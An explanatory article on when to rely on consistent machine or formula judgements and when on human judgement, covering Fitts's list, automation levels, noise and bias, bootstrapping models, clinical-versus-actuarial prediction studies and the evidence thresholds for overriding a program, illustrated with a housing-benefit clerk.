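# When to rely on machine consistency and when on human judgement in AI-assisted work

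## What do automation, autonomy, consistency and reliance mean?

In AI-assisted work, a machine supplies some of the information, advice or action and a person supplies the rest. Psychologists and engineers have argued about how to divide such work since at least the early 1950s, when the machines were radar sets and autopilots. A machine can treat the same case the same way every time, which people do not, but a person can notice something that nobody told the machine about and see that a rule does not fit the case.

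For example, a clerk in a welfare office might use a program to help her decide claims for housing benefit. For each claim, the program reads the application, calculates the claimant's income, compares it with the legal limit and recommends paying or refusing. The clerk can accept the recommendation or set it aside, which is called an override.

### Automation and autonomy

Automation is a machine carrying out a task whose method and limits people set beforehand. The program's income calculation is automation in this sense, since someone at the ministry wrote the formula and the program applies it to whatever numbers come in. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines it slightly differently, as a device doing independently what a human used to do. That definition is based on what the machine replaces and doesn't specify how much the machine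 may decide for itself.

Autonomy is the freedom to choose how to do a task and when to depart from the usual method. A program can appear to have this freedom when it has none. In the late 1970s, engineers at MIT worked out commands for a remotely controlled arm to take a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the resistance exceeded a set force, the nut was still on the thread, so the program repeated the turn and the pull. The arm would behave differently on a long bolt and a short one, but a person had written both branches and chosen the force. The arm would have had some autonomy if it could have decided to use another method, such as sawing through the bolt.

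People also have varying amounts of autonomy, so the word is unclear unless we specify whose autonomy we mean. Mars rovers can put themselves into a safe mode and restart on their own, while astronauts on a spacewalk may have to wait for ground controllers to write or change a procedure. The clerk could be in a similar position to the astronauts. If every override needs a written justification and a manager's signature, she has very little autonomy, even if the program is simple and its output is labelled a "recommendation". Giving the program more autonomy doesn't have to reduce hers. It might choose which documents to request, and in what order, while she keeps the power to reopen anything it has done.

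### Fitts's list

*Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) is the best-known attempt to say which tasks should go to people and which to machines. It came from ten psychologists advising the American board planning a new air traffic control system. They listed six abilities in which people seemed to surpass the machines of the day and five in which machines seemed to surpass people.

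| People | Machines |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | "Ability to perform repetitive, routine tasks" |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
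| Reasoning inductively, from many observations to a principle | Doing many things at once |
| "Ability to exercise judgment" | |

Later writers called it the MABA-MABA list, from "men are better at, machines are better at".

The entries on repetition and judgement matter most here. Fitts and colleagues wrote that on routine tasks machines make fewer errors than people, give "far more uniform" responses, and do not get bored. Their example of judgement was an experienced controller who handles a new kind of emergency by drawing on similar ones. They concluded that a system needs people with judgement to the degree that its designers fail to reduce the work to logical, pre-set procedures. By this rule, the program at the welfare office would apply the income formula, and the clerk would handle the case of a claimant who fled their home without any papers.

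Duties often can't be separated cleanly, which is a problem if a manager takes the list literally and gives each of the clerk's duties to the better performer. Before the program arrived, the clerk added up income by reading payslips and the letters that came with them, and she sometimes learned from a letter that a claimant had a disabled child and might qualify for more. The program adds faster, but it also removes her reason to open the letter. Nobody had listed "noticing the child" as a duty, because it happened while she was adding up the income. Dekker and Woods (2002) make this objection more generally in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, arguing that automation transforms the way people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so a tally of who does what misses automation's real effects.

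A literal reading of the 1951 list also assumes that abilities don't change. Machines have improved, and programs that learn from examples now do a kind of inductive reasoning, which the list reserved for people. Human abilities change too, and often decline when people stop practising. Fitts and colleagues warned that nobody could foresee what machines might do in future, and that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some skill in manual control. The list became far better known than the warnings that accompanied it, and Fitts wrote in 1962 that trying to make a list had been a trap.

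Another objection is that the comparison measures people against machines. According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), published on Dekker's website, human engineering tried from the beginning to make people perform as reliably as the machines beside them, through training, design and automation. An office that scores its clerks by how often they match the program does the same, and it marks them down for disagreeing with the program even when that is their job.

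Still, someone has to decide whether the program or the clerk adds up the income. Dekker and Woods would rather ask how to make people and machines work well together, which is a good question but does not settle that choice. The list seems most useful as a rough first guess at each side's strengths, to check against the actual job.

### Levels and stages of automation

Most real arrangements fall somewhere between the machine doing a task and the person doing it. Fitts and colleagues described four possibilities for air traffic control: fully automatic control, automatic control with a human monitor, semi-automatic control with people performing the critical functions, and human control with better displays and computers. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) later set out a widely cited ten-level scale, running from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything, in *Human and Computer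 Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Sheridan later explained in his book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the scale was meant to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that it gave designers no guidance, but its inventors had never intended it to.

An aviation paper from MITRE, an American research organisation, summarises a shorter scale that Endsley and Kiris proposed in 1995. The scale fits the clerk's work well.

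| Level | What happens to a claim |
|---|---|
| None | The clerk decides and acts; the program does nothing |
| Decision support | The program suggests; the clerk decides and acts |
| Consensual AI | The program decides, and the clerk has to concur |
| Monitored AI | The program decides and acts unless the clerk vetoes |
| Full automation | The program decides and acts; the clerk does nothing |

Decision support and consensual AI can show a clerk the same recommendation above the same button, but with decision support she makes the decision herself, while with consensual AI she checks the system's decision. Employers often choose some form of sign-off. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* gives the example of Amazon, which has reportedly required junior and mid-level software engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

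Outside the research on levels, people more often talk of a human "in the loop" (approving each decision), "on the loop" (watching, and able to step in) or "out of the loop". Ivanov (2022), in *Automated decision-making*, argues that leaving the human out suits quick, standardised, frequent decisions in a well-defined context where a mistake does little harm. Complex decisions with uncertain outcomes and serious ethical issues, in Ivanov's view, need a person in or on the loop. Ivanov did not test this conceptual argument by experiment, but it matches what many offices would do by instinct. An office can also mix the arrangements case by case. Under deferral, the machine decides the cases it handles well and passes the rest to a person.

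A single scale hides one more thing, which is that a job has parts. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the functions of a system into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree:

1. Acquiring information: the program fetches tax records and payslips.
2. Analysing it: the program works out the claimant's income and compares it with the limit.
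3. Selecting a decision: the program recommends refusal.
4. Carrying it out: the program sends the letter and stops the payment.

An office might automate the fetching completely and leave the letter to the clerk. That office would be hard to place on a ten-point scale, yet it matters which stages are automated, because an early error carries through to the later ones. If the program fetched last year's payslips, a clerk with full power to decide will base the decision on the wrong income. Parasuraman and colleagues agree with Dekker and Woods that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, but they conclude instead that designers should choose carefully which functions to automate, and how far.

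None of these schemes determines how the person will behave. One clerk may keep second-guessing a highly automated program, while another approves every suggestion from a less automated one without reading it.

### Consistency and accuracy

Consistency means giving the same output for the same case every time. Accuracy is how often, or how closely, outputs match the truth. Suppose the law entitles a claimant to £100 a week, and the same file comes up five times in a year under different names, so nobody recognises it. The program awards £90 every time. The clerk awards £85, £95, £100, £105 and £115.

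The program is perfectly consistent and always wrong. It makes a systematic error, one that leans the same way each time and does not average out; statisticians call this bias. The clerk's awards average exactly £100, so she has no systematic error, but they scatter. The scatter is noise, meaning unwanted variation between judgements that should be identical. A common way to put both kinds of error on one scale is to square each miss and take the average, which splits into two parts:

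mean squared error = (systematic error)² + (noise)²

Noise here is the standard deviation of the judgements. The program scores 10² + 0² = 100. The clerk has no systematic error, and her squared misses are 225, 25, 0, 25 and 225, which also average 100. The two are therefore equally inaccurate on this measure, despite the program's perfect consistency. The clerk's average miss is slightly smaller, at £8 against the program's £10.

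Claimants may not see the two as equal, because the program leaves everyone £10 short, while the clerk's errors vary from day to day and overpaying one family does not help another. The program's fault is easier to fix once someone finds it, because adding £10 to every award corrects them all, whereas no single correction would fix the clerk's errors. But the program's fault is harder to find, because five identical awards look reliable.

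One way to make an inconsistent person's decisions consistent is to use a model of the judge, which in the clerk's case is a formula fitted to her past awards and then used to set new ones in her place. The formula keeps her general policy, along with any systematic error in it, but removes the day-to-day variation. Psychologists have long tested whether this improves judgement. The formula gives the same answer to the same case because it follows a fixed procedure, as did the machines that Fitts and colleagues had in mind, whereas a language model that picks its words partly by chance may give different answers.

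### Reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a machine, and reliance is what a person does with its output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish the two because someone may have to rely on a system they distrust. In the definition the paper adopts, appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. Over-reliance is accepting wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting correct output. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call over-reliance "misuse".

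The table shows the four possible outcomes for a yes-or-no claim, with invented counts for a hundred claims.

| | Clerk accepts | Clerk rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right (90 claims) | Appropriate reliance: 86 | Under-reliance: 4 |
| Machine wrong (10 claims) | Over-reliance: 7 | Correct override: 3 |

The clerk agreed with the program on 93 of 100 claims. She caught only three of its ten mistakes and rejected four good recommendations, so the office got 89 claims right. The program alone would have got 90. Offices that have a clerk review a program's recommendations usually hope for complementarity, where the person and the machine together outperform the better of the two alone. This office didn't achieve it, despite paying for a clerk.

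Agreement is also a poor measure of reliance because the clerk may have reached the same answer without relying on the program. Raees and Papangelis therefore left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or changes of mind. They kept 22 studies from 729 search results, and 20 of those tested novices, so the results may not apply to experienced clerks. They found no settled way of measuring appropriate reliance even among these 22 studies.

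Over-reliance is an outcome, and automation bias is one possible cause of it. Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output more weight than its record warrants and to discount contrary evidence. Over-reliance can also occur without it. If the program has been right on 95 of the last 100 claims and nothing in the file contradicts its recommendation, a clerk who accepts that recommendation when it is wrong has over-relied without being unreasonable. If a payslip in front of her shows a different income and she accepts the recommendation anyway, automation bias becomes the more likely explanation.

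The mistakes that follow come in two kinds. In an error of commission, the clerk acts on wrong machine advice, as when the program recommends refusing a valid claim and she refuses it. In an error of omission, she misses a problem because the machine did not point it out. Suppose the program also flags suspicious claims, but fails to flag a man who has applied twice under two spellings of his name. Before the program came, the clerk would have checked for that. Now she sees no flag and pays both claims. This error belongs in the over-reliance cell only if one counts the missing flag as advice that nothing was wrong. It will not show up in the records of an office that logs only which recommendations its clerks accepted and rejected.

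## Why can a machine judge better just by being consistent?

Psychologists have argued since the 1960s that a model fitted only to a person's past judgements, such as the formula based on the clerk's awards, can judge better than that person. They call this method bootstrapping. Statisticians use the same name for an unrelated way of resampling data.

### The argument from noise

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) introduced the argument with an invented psychologist at a suicide prevention centre, who rates how likely each caller is to attempt suicide. His ratings have a correlation of about .40 with what the callers go on to do, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Goldberg asked whether anyone could raise this to .50 without finding out what had happened to any of the callers. He thought it might be possible because the psychologist "has his days". When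 he is bored, ill or distracted, he rates a caller differently than he would have the day before.

The argument has four steps:

1. Each rating is the answer that the psychologist's usual policy would give, plus a random error that depends on the day.
2. The random error has nothing to do with the caller, so over many calls it can only make the ratings less accurate.
3. A formula gives the same answer to the same case every time, so it has no random error.
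4. A formula that copies the psychologist's policy will therefore be more accurate than the psychologist.

The arithmetic of mean squared error shows why the second step holds. Suppose the clerk judges the same claim many times, and write each award as

award = correct amount + b + e

where b is her systematic error, which stays the same, and e is her random error, which changes each time and averages zero. She misses by b + e, and the square of that is b² + 2be + e². Over many awards 2be averages zero, because e does. That leaves b² plus the average of e², which is her noise squared and can't be negative. Awards that are too high and too low cancel out in her average award, but every one of them still adds to her mean squared error.

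If the correct award is £100 and hers average £95 with noise of £10, she scores 25 + 100 = 125. A formula that always awarded £95 would score 25, without containing any better knowledge of housing law. But the formula has to stay roughly at her average. One that always awarded £85 would score 225, which is worse than her 125.

Noise lowers correlations too. If it is unrelated to the truth, then

accuracy of the ratings = accuracy of the policy × √reliability

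where reliability is the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from the policy. Suppose the psychologist's policy had an accuracy of .50 and his ratings a reliability of .64. The ratings would then reach only .50 × .80 = .40. A formula that applied his policy every time would get back to .50, which is the improvement Goldberg asked about.

### When does the formula beat the person?

The fourth step is the weakest, because the formula may not copy the whole policy. To build one, a researcher describes many cases by the same numerical cues, asks the judge to rate them, and runs a regression to find the weighted sum of cues that best predicts the ratings. But the clerk may follow rules that a weighted sum can't express, such as treating rent arrears as serious only when the claimant has no savings. If she is right to do that, the formula leaves out some of her skill along with her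 noise.

Goldberg used the lens model equation to compare the loss with the gain. The name comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who described people as seeing the thing they want to judge through a set of imperfect cues. The equation splits a judge's accuracy into two parts:

rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| rₐ | The judge's accuracy: the correlation between the ratings and the truth |
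| Rₑ | How well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth |
| Rₛ | How well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judge's ratings |
| G | The correlation between those two weighted sums, which is high when the judge's weights resemble the best ones |
| C | The correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, which is positive when the judge notices something true that a weighted sum misses |

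The formula follows its own weights exactly, so for the formula Rₛ is 1. The second part of the equation then vanishes, and the formula's accuracy is simply G·Rₑ. Subtracting the judge's accuracy from this gives the condition for the formula to win:

G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) > C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

The left side is the accuracy the judge loses by departing from the weights, and the right side is the accuracy the judge gains when those departures are correct. If the departures are pure noise, C is zero, and the formula is more accurate than the judge as long as the judge's weights have any validity. If the judge never departs from the weights, both sides are zero, and the judge and the formula are equally accurate.

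Later researchers often call Rₛ the judge's "consistency", which can be misleading. A clerk who applied a complicated rule the same way every day would be perfectly consistent, but her Rₛ would be below 1 because no weighted sum could fully predict her awards. To measure consistency directly, a researcher has to give the same person the same case more than once.

### Goldberg's 29 psychologists

Goldberg tested the condition on data that another psychologist, Paul Meehl, had collected on 861 psychiatric patients from seven American hospitals and clinics. Each patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis and had taken the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that produces 11 scores. Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to use the scores to rate every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. The task looked hard for a formula because clinicians generally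 believed that the two diagnoses differed in the pattern of the scores and that no simple sum would capture it.

Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses, and then checked both against the diagnoses. The formula was more accurate than the psychologist for 25 of the 29 psychologists, and for the other four it was behind by .01 or less. But the average correlation rose only from .28 to .31. To check that the formulas also worked on new patients, Goldberg built them from a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest. They were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

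The average values across the psychologists were G = .68, Rₑ = .46, Rₛ = .77 and C = .08. Putting them into the condition gives

.68 × .46 × .23 = .072 on the left

.08 × .89 × .64 = .046 on the right

The formula does better by .026, close to the .028 that Goldberg reported from unrounded figures. The psychologists evidently noticed something that a weighted sum did not capture, and losing it cancelled more than half of the benefit of removing their other departures from the formula.

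The result also varied between groups of patients, as the equation predicts. In a group of 181 patients, C was .19, the highest of the seven groups, and the average psychologist did better than the formula by .07. In the smallest group, with 42 patients, C was −.16, so the psychologists' departures from their weights tended to be wrong, and the formula did better by .10.

### Does the result hold in other tasks?

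*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined 78 papers that used the lens model, covering 259 task settings and almost 320,000 judgements. The judges' average accuracy was .55, and the estimated accuracy of formulas modelled on their judgements was .64. That estimate, G·Rₑ, was calculated from the same cases the researchers had used to fit the formulas, and Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that only new cases can provide a real test.

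The formulas had a larger advantage when the judges were less expert, when they had no chance to learn the task, and when the experimenter gave them the cues ready-made. These conditions don't fit an experienced clerk very well. She has to find much of what matters by reading letters and payslips, so a formula might improve on her judgement by less than these averages suggest.

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) included only tasks that resembled real decisions and left out studies that gave judges feedback. Its 52 tasks ranged from diagnosing heart disease to forecasting hail. The formula did better than the judge in 42 of them, with an average gain of .07 (95% confidence interval .01 to .13). The gain was .12 for novices but only .03 for experts, where the interval ran from −.07 to .10. That interval includes zero, so it isn't clear from these figures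 that copying an expert helps.

Kaufmann and Wittmann also made a second estimate that corrected for measurement error and other flaws in the original studies. The average gain rose to .23, and experts now seemed to benefit more than novices, at .22 against .17. The second estimate used a smaller set of 44 tasks, and they warn against comparing it directly with the first, though they consider the corrected figures more accurate. Because the two analyses differ on who benefits more, it seems safer to expect a gain nearer .07 until someone explains the difference.

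### How much of the improvement comes from consistency?

When a formula beats an expert, consistency may explain only a small part of the difference, as Goldberg's results show. The typical psychologist's judgements had a correlation of .28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula copied from a psychologist had .31. A simple formula that Goldberg had earlier worked out from actual diagnoses, which adds three of the MMPI scores and subtracts two others, had .44. Both kinds of formula are perfectly consistent, so consistency can't explain the gap between .31 and .44. Replacing the psychologists with formulas copied from them accounted for only .03 of the total improvement of .16, and better weights accounted for the other .13.

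More consistent people weren't necessarily better judges either. Goldberg found no relationship between Rₛ and accuracy among the 29 psychologists. Karelaia and Hogarth compared task settings instead of people and found a correlation of .52 between Rₛ and accuracy, but G correlated more strongly with accuracy, at .77. So an office that wanted to copy its best clerk couldn't identify her by picking the most predictable one.

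*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a more direct test. If a copied formula works because it captures the expert's wisdom and removes the noise, it should beat a formula with arbitrary weights, which is just as consistent but contains no wisdom. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan created 10,000 formulas with random weights for each of five tasks. They made sure that each cue counted in the right direction, so that better test scores always raised a student's predicted grades. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. The table shows the average correlations with the correct answer.

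| Task | Judge | Formula copied from judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's task) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Students' grades, judged at Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

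The random formulas beat the human judges in four of the five tasks and matched them in the fifth. Overall, the random formulas did about as well as the formulas copied from the judges, and equal weights did better than either. The judges' weights therefore seem to have added little beyond knowing whether each cue should raise or lower the prediction. The ellipse experiment was an exception. The copied formulas beat the random ones by .05, perhaps because the judges saw the correct answer after every attempt, which may have helped them learn useful weights.

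How much of the improvement comes from consistency also depends on the task. With the Illinois judges, a formula that copied them raised accuracy by .17, and switching to equal weights added another .10. With the faculty ratings, copying added .06 and equal weights another .23. The judges' score of .19 on that task is uncertain, because the admissions committee had changed its rating scale and Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students to calculate it. The gain from copying also includes more than the removal of noise, since the formula drops any complicated rules that the judge applied consistently but wrongly.

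Random and equal weights do so well because changing the weights often makes little difference to the results. For example, one formula might count cue X twice as much as cue Y, and another might count Y twice as much as X. If the two cues are unrelated and measured on the same scale, the formulas' results still have a correlation of .80. When the cues are related, as school grades and test scores usually are, the results tend to be even more similar.

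Fitted weights can be worse than equal ones if there are too few cases to estimate them from. Dawes puts the requirement at 15 to 20 cases per cue. A welfare office with ten cues would need 150 to 200 claims for which it knew the correct decision. Until it had them, it might do better to put the cues on a common scale and add them up.

People still have to decide which cues to include and whether each one counts for or against. Dawes thinks experts are good at this but bad at combining the cues afterwards. He quotes his earlier conclusion with Corrigan that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add".

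In a study of Hodgkin's disease by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn, three pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients, coded what they saw, and then rated how severe each case was overall. All of the patients later died, and the overall ratings had almost no relation to how long they had survived. A regression that used the pathologists' own codes did predict survival. But formulas copied from the pathologists' judgments had a gain of −.01 in Kaufmann and Wittmann's list. Consistency doesn't help if the expert's way of combining the evidence is worthless.

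### Averaging several people

Averaging several people's judgements also reduces noise. Suppose four clerks judge the £100 claim independently, each with noise of £10 and no systematic error. The noise in their average is £10 divided by the square root of four, or £5, so its mean squared error is 25. The program that always awards £90 has a mean squared error of 100. Four inconsistent people can therefore be more accurate together than one consistent machine. This only works to the extent that their errors are independent, and averaging can't remove an error they all share. If all four had learned the same wrong rule about child benefit, their average would include the resulting error.

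Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists for each patient. The average had a correlation of .35 with the diagnoses, compared with .28 for the typical psychologist and .31 for the typical copied formula. Only four psychologists beat the average, and nobody could have identified them without knowing the diagnoses.

A formula copied from the average did slightly worse than the average, at .33. Averaging had already removed much of what a formula would remove, and Rₛ had risen from .77 to .89. Goldberg concluded that pooling people may generally be more powerful than copying one of them. Pooling also takes much more of the psychologists' time, because each of them has to judge every patient. He suggested that where their time is short, the whole group could judge one set of cases and a formula copied from their average could be used after that, with little loss of accuracy.

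The gain from consistency depends on how much people's judgements of the same case vary, which organisations often don't know. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes a way to measure this variation, called a noise audit. In one audit, underwriters at an insurance company independently set premiums for the same realistic cases. For each pair of underwriters, the researchers divided the difference between the two premiums by their average. Executives at the company had expected a typical difference of about 10%. The median was 55%, equivalent to one underwriter asking for $9,500 and another for $16,700.

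Most organisations could carry out an audit like this, because it doesn't require anyone to know the right premium. For the same reason, it can't show which underwriter was closer to the right premium, or whether a formula would be closer than either. A company that copied one underwriter therefore wouldn't know whether it had chosen the right one. The audit also mixes differences between underwriters with each underwriter's own inconsistency from day to day. One underwriter might always charge more than another for the same risk, even if both were perfectly consistent. A customer's premium would then depend on who happened to handle the case, but this isn't the day-to-day unreliability that Goldberg had in mind.

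### Formulas against experts

Researchers have compared experts with formulas based on outcomes more often than with formulas copied from the experts. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces these comparisons back to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 prisoners released on parole in Illinois. Burgess listed 21 factors, such as the prisoner's age and number of previous offences, and counted how many were in each prisoner's favour. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. They were slightly better than Burgess's count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

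In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of students' grades with those of an equation. The equation used only an aptitude test and the student's school record. The counsellors had both of these, plus personality tests, a long personal questionnaire and an interview with each student. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men. There were about 20 such studies when Meehl reviewed the subject in a 1954 book, and nearly 100 for Dawes, Faust and Meehl to draw on by 1989. In almost all of them, the formulas equalled or beat the experts.

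Grove and Meehl report a review of 136 studies of health and human behaviour comparing experts' predictions with those of formulas. They counted a win only if the difference was large enough to matter in practice, such as 60% of predictions correct against 50%. The formula won in 64 studies, the experts won in 8, and the two were roughly level in the other 64. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the full report on the same research, gives a range of 6% to 16% for the share of studies in which experts did substantially better. The 8 studies out of 136 are about 6%, the bottom of that range. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas than less experienced ones.

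Grove and Meehl looked for something the eight exceptions had in common, hoping to find an area in which experts could specialise, but found nothing. They think the most likely explanation is chance, together with the extra information the experts often had. They also argue that a tie should count in the formula's favour because a formula is usually cheaper. This is reasonable for an office with thousands of claims to decide, although it is an argument about cost, not accuracy.

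A 1976 study of bankruptcy forecasts by Robert Libby shows how hard it can be to establish that people judge better than formulas built to imitate them. Libby gave 43 bank loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 companies and asked which companies would fail within three years. The officers classified 74% correctly, against 72% for the formulas, and Libby reported that most officers had beaten their own formula. Goldberg then pointed out that a few extreme values were distorting the ratios. After he rescaled the ratios, 72% of the formulas beat the officers they imitated. According to Dawes, the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly, and only 9 of the 43 officers did better.

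Dawes argued that the best individuals in these studies didn't do well enough to support the claim, often made by defenders of expert judgement, that the researchers had picked the wrong experts. Only 5 of Goldberg's 29 psychologists beat equal weights, and none beat the best weighted sum. At Illinois, none of the judges beat equal weights. Better judges may exist somewhere, but Dawes complained that critics had had 25 years to produce them.

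Another objection, from Remus and Jenicke, is that measuring accuracy by correlation ignores how serious different mistakes are. Dawes replied that in most social decisions, such as university admissions, the aim is to choose the best of a group, so ranking people correctly is what matters. His reply works for admissions, but a clerk deciding housing claims has to give each family the right amount. A program that underpaid every family by £10 would still have a perfect correlation of 1 with the correct awards. Most of the correlations in this research therefore can't reveal a systematic error of that kind.

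The long record of formulas beating experts is also weaker evidence for consistency than it first appears. Most of these formulas were built using known outcomes or earlier research, so they may have had better weights than the experts as well as less noise. In Grove and Meehl's review, the most successful formulas were regressions, and unweighted sums of raw scores did less well. This doesn't necessarily contradict Dawes's results with equal weights, because he put the cues on a common scale before adding them.

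The comparisons were fair to the experts in that the formula never had more information than they did. In most of the studies Grove and Meehl included, the experts had everything the formula had and more. Grove and Meehl left out studies in which the expert and the formula each had information the other lacked, as well as comparisons in which experts could skip the hardest cases while the formula had to predict them all. Extra information did not generally give the experts an advantage, although a person sometimes knows a decisive fact that no formula includes, such as that someone has just broken a leg. Grove, Zald and colleagues found that experts did relatively worse against formulas when the evidence included clinical interviews.

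## When should a person's knowledge of the context overrule the machine?

When the clerk sets aside a recommendation, she is in effect saying that the program's track record doesn't apply to this case. She might have any of three reasons. She may know a decisive fact that the program lacks, for instance because the landlord has just phoned to say the claimant moved out last week. The world may have changed since the ministry built the program, so that a rent it flags as suspicious is now normal. Or the program may have all the facts and apply the rule correctly, but the rule gives a bad result for this family.

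Skill at one of these is little evidence of skill at another. A clerk who quickly spots a missing fact may have no special insight into whether a rule is fair. It is also much easier to check later whether the claimant had moved out than whether a rule was unfair, which people may dispute for years.

### A decisive fact that the machine lacks

The standard example comes from Meehl's 1954 book. A sociologist has an equation that uses cues such as a professor's age and academic subject to predict whether he will go to the cinema tonight, and it gives a probability of .90. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Meehl thought no sensible sociologist would stick with the equation.

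The equation leaves out broken legs because they are rare. A sample of several hundred people might not include one, so the sociologist would have no data for estimating a weight. He can still use the fact because he knows that a broken leg makes it hard to get to the cinema. Adding a cue for broken legs wouldn't solve the general problem, since the professor might instead be in prison, snowed in, or at the birth of his daughter.

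Dawes, Faust and Meehl, in their 1989 review, allowed three situations in which a person might do better than a formula:

- The person has a good theory of how something works, and can use it to predict a case unlike any in the records.
- The person knows a rare but decisive fact, such as the broken leg.
- The person recognises a complicated pattern that nobody has managed to put into a formula, as people do with faces.

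Programs now recognise faces well, so the exception for recognising patterns has shrunk since 1989. Dawes, Faust and Meehl also doubted that clinicians made good use of any of the three exceptions. Clinicians who were free to depart from a formula seemed to do so too often, and they overturned more correct conclusions than wrong ones.

### How sure does the person have to be?

Suppose that the decision is yes or no and that both kinds of mistake cost the same. Overriding then means swapping one answer for the other, which corrects a mistake if the program was wrong and creates one if it was right. If the clerk overrides n recommendations, and the program was wrong in a share p of them, then

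change in correct decisions = np − n(1 − p) = n(2p − 1)

This is positive only if p is more than one half, so overriding helps only if the machine is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. In the earlier example of a hundred claims, the program was wrong in only three of the clerk's seven overrides, so the office did worse with her than it would have without her.

A threshold of one half may sound easy to meet, but an accurate program is seldom wrong, so it takes strong evidence to push the chance of a mistake that high. Let a be the program's accuracy, and let L be how many times likelier the new fact is when the program is wrong than when it is right. By Bayes' rule,

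odds that the program is wrong, given the fact = L × (1 − a)/a

The clerk should override the program when these odds are above 1, which means L is greater than a/(1 − a). For a program that is right 83% of the time, this threshold is .83/.17, or about 4.9.

A fact can be a real warning sign and still not justify overruling the program. Suppose the program decides 1,000 claims and gets 830 right and 170 wrong. In some files, the clerk notices that the landlord's letter contradicts the tenancy dates on the form. This happens in 83 of the 830 correct claims (10%) and 34 of the 170 wrong ones (20%). The contradiction is twice as common when the program is wrong, so she is right to find it suspicious. But if she overrides all 117 of these recommendations, she corrects 34 mistakes and makes 83 new ones. She would break even only if the contradiction turned up in about 49% of the claims the program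 got wrong.

If the predicted probability that someone will go to the cinema is .90, L has to be above 9 to justify overruling the prediction. A broken leg easily meets this test, since people who have just broken a leg are presumably far more than nine times as common among those who unexpectedly stay at home as among those who go to the cinema as predicted.

Unequal costs move the threshold. Let M be the cost of following a wrong recommendation and K the cost of overriding a right one. Overriding now pays when pM is greater than (1 − p)K, which gives

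p > K/(K + M), or L > (a/(1 − a)) × (K/M)

Suppose that wrongly refusing a family is four times as bad as wrongly paying one. If the program recommends refusal, the clerk should override it when she thinks there is more than a one in five chance that it is wrong. If it recommends payment, she should override it only when she thinks that chance is more than four in five. The table shows how many times more likely the new fact must be when the program is wrong than when it is right to justify an override.

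| Program's accuracy | Both mistakes cost the same | Following a wrong recommendation costs 4 times as much | Overriding a right one costs 4 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 4.9 | 1.2 | 19.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.3 | 36 |
| 95% | 19 | 4.8 | 76 |
| 99% | 99 | 24.8 | 396 |

As the program becomes more accurate, the clerk needs stronger reasons to override it, and at 99% accuracy very few letters from landlords would be strong enough. The first column should show the program's accuracy for the type of recommendation she is reviewing. If the ministry has already set a high threshold for refusals, the program's refusals may be right 95% of the time even though its overall accuracy is 83%. The clerk should then start from 95% when she reviews a refusal.

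The threshold also applies only to yes-or-no decisions. When the clerk sets an amount, she can make a partial adjustment to the program's figure. If the correct award averages £6 more than that figure in cases where the file contains a certain letter, adding £6 in those cases lowers the mean squared error, even if the program was exactly right in most of them.

### Do people meet this threshold?

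Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe two tests in which clinicians saw a formula's answer and could depart from it. In one, from 1984, the psychologists Leli and Filskov tested a rule for diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. The rule classified 83% of new cases correctly. Working from the same data, inexperienced clinicians got 63% right and experienced ones 58%. When they also saw the rule's answer, the inexperienced clinicians improved to 68% and the experienced ones to 75%.

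Seeing the rule helped both groups, but both would have done better by copying it. Since the diagnosis was yes or no, more than half of their departures from the rule must have been wrong. If the experienced clinicians departed from it in 20 of 100 cases, for example, they must have corrected six of its mistakes and replaced 14 of its correct answers with wrong ones.

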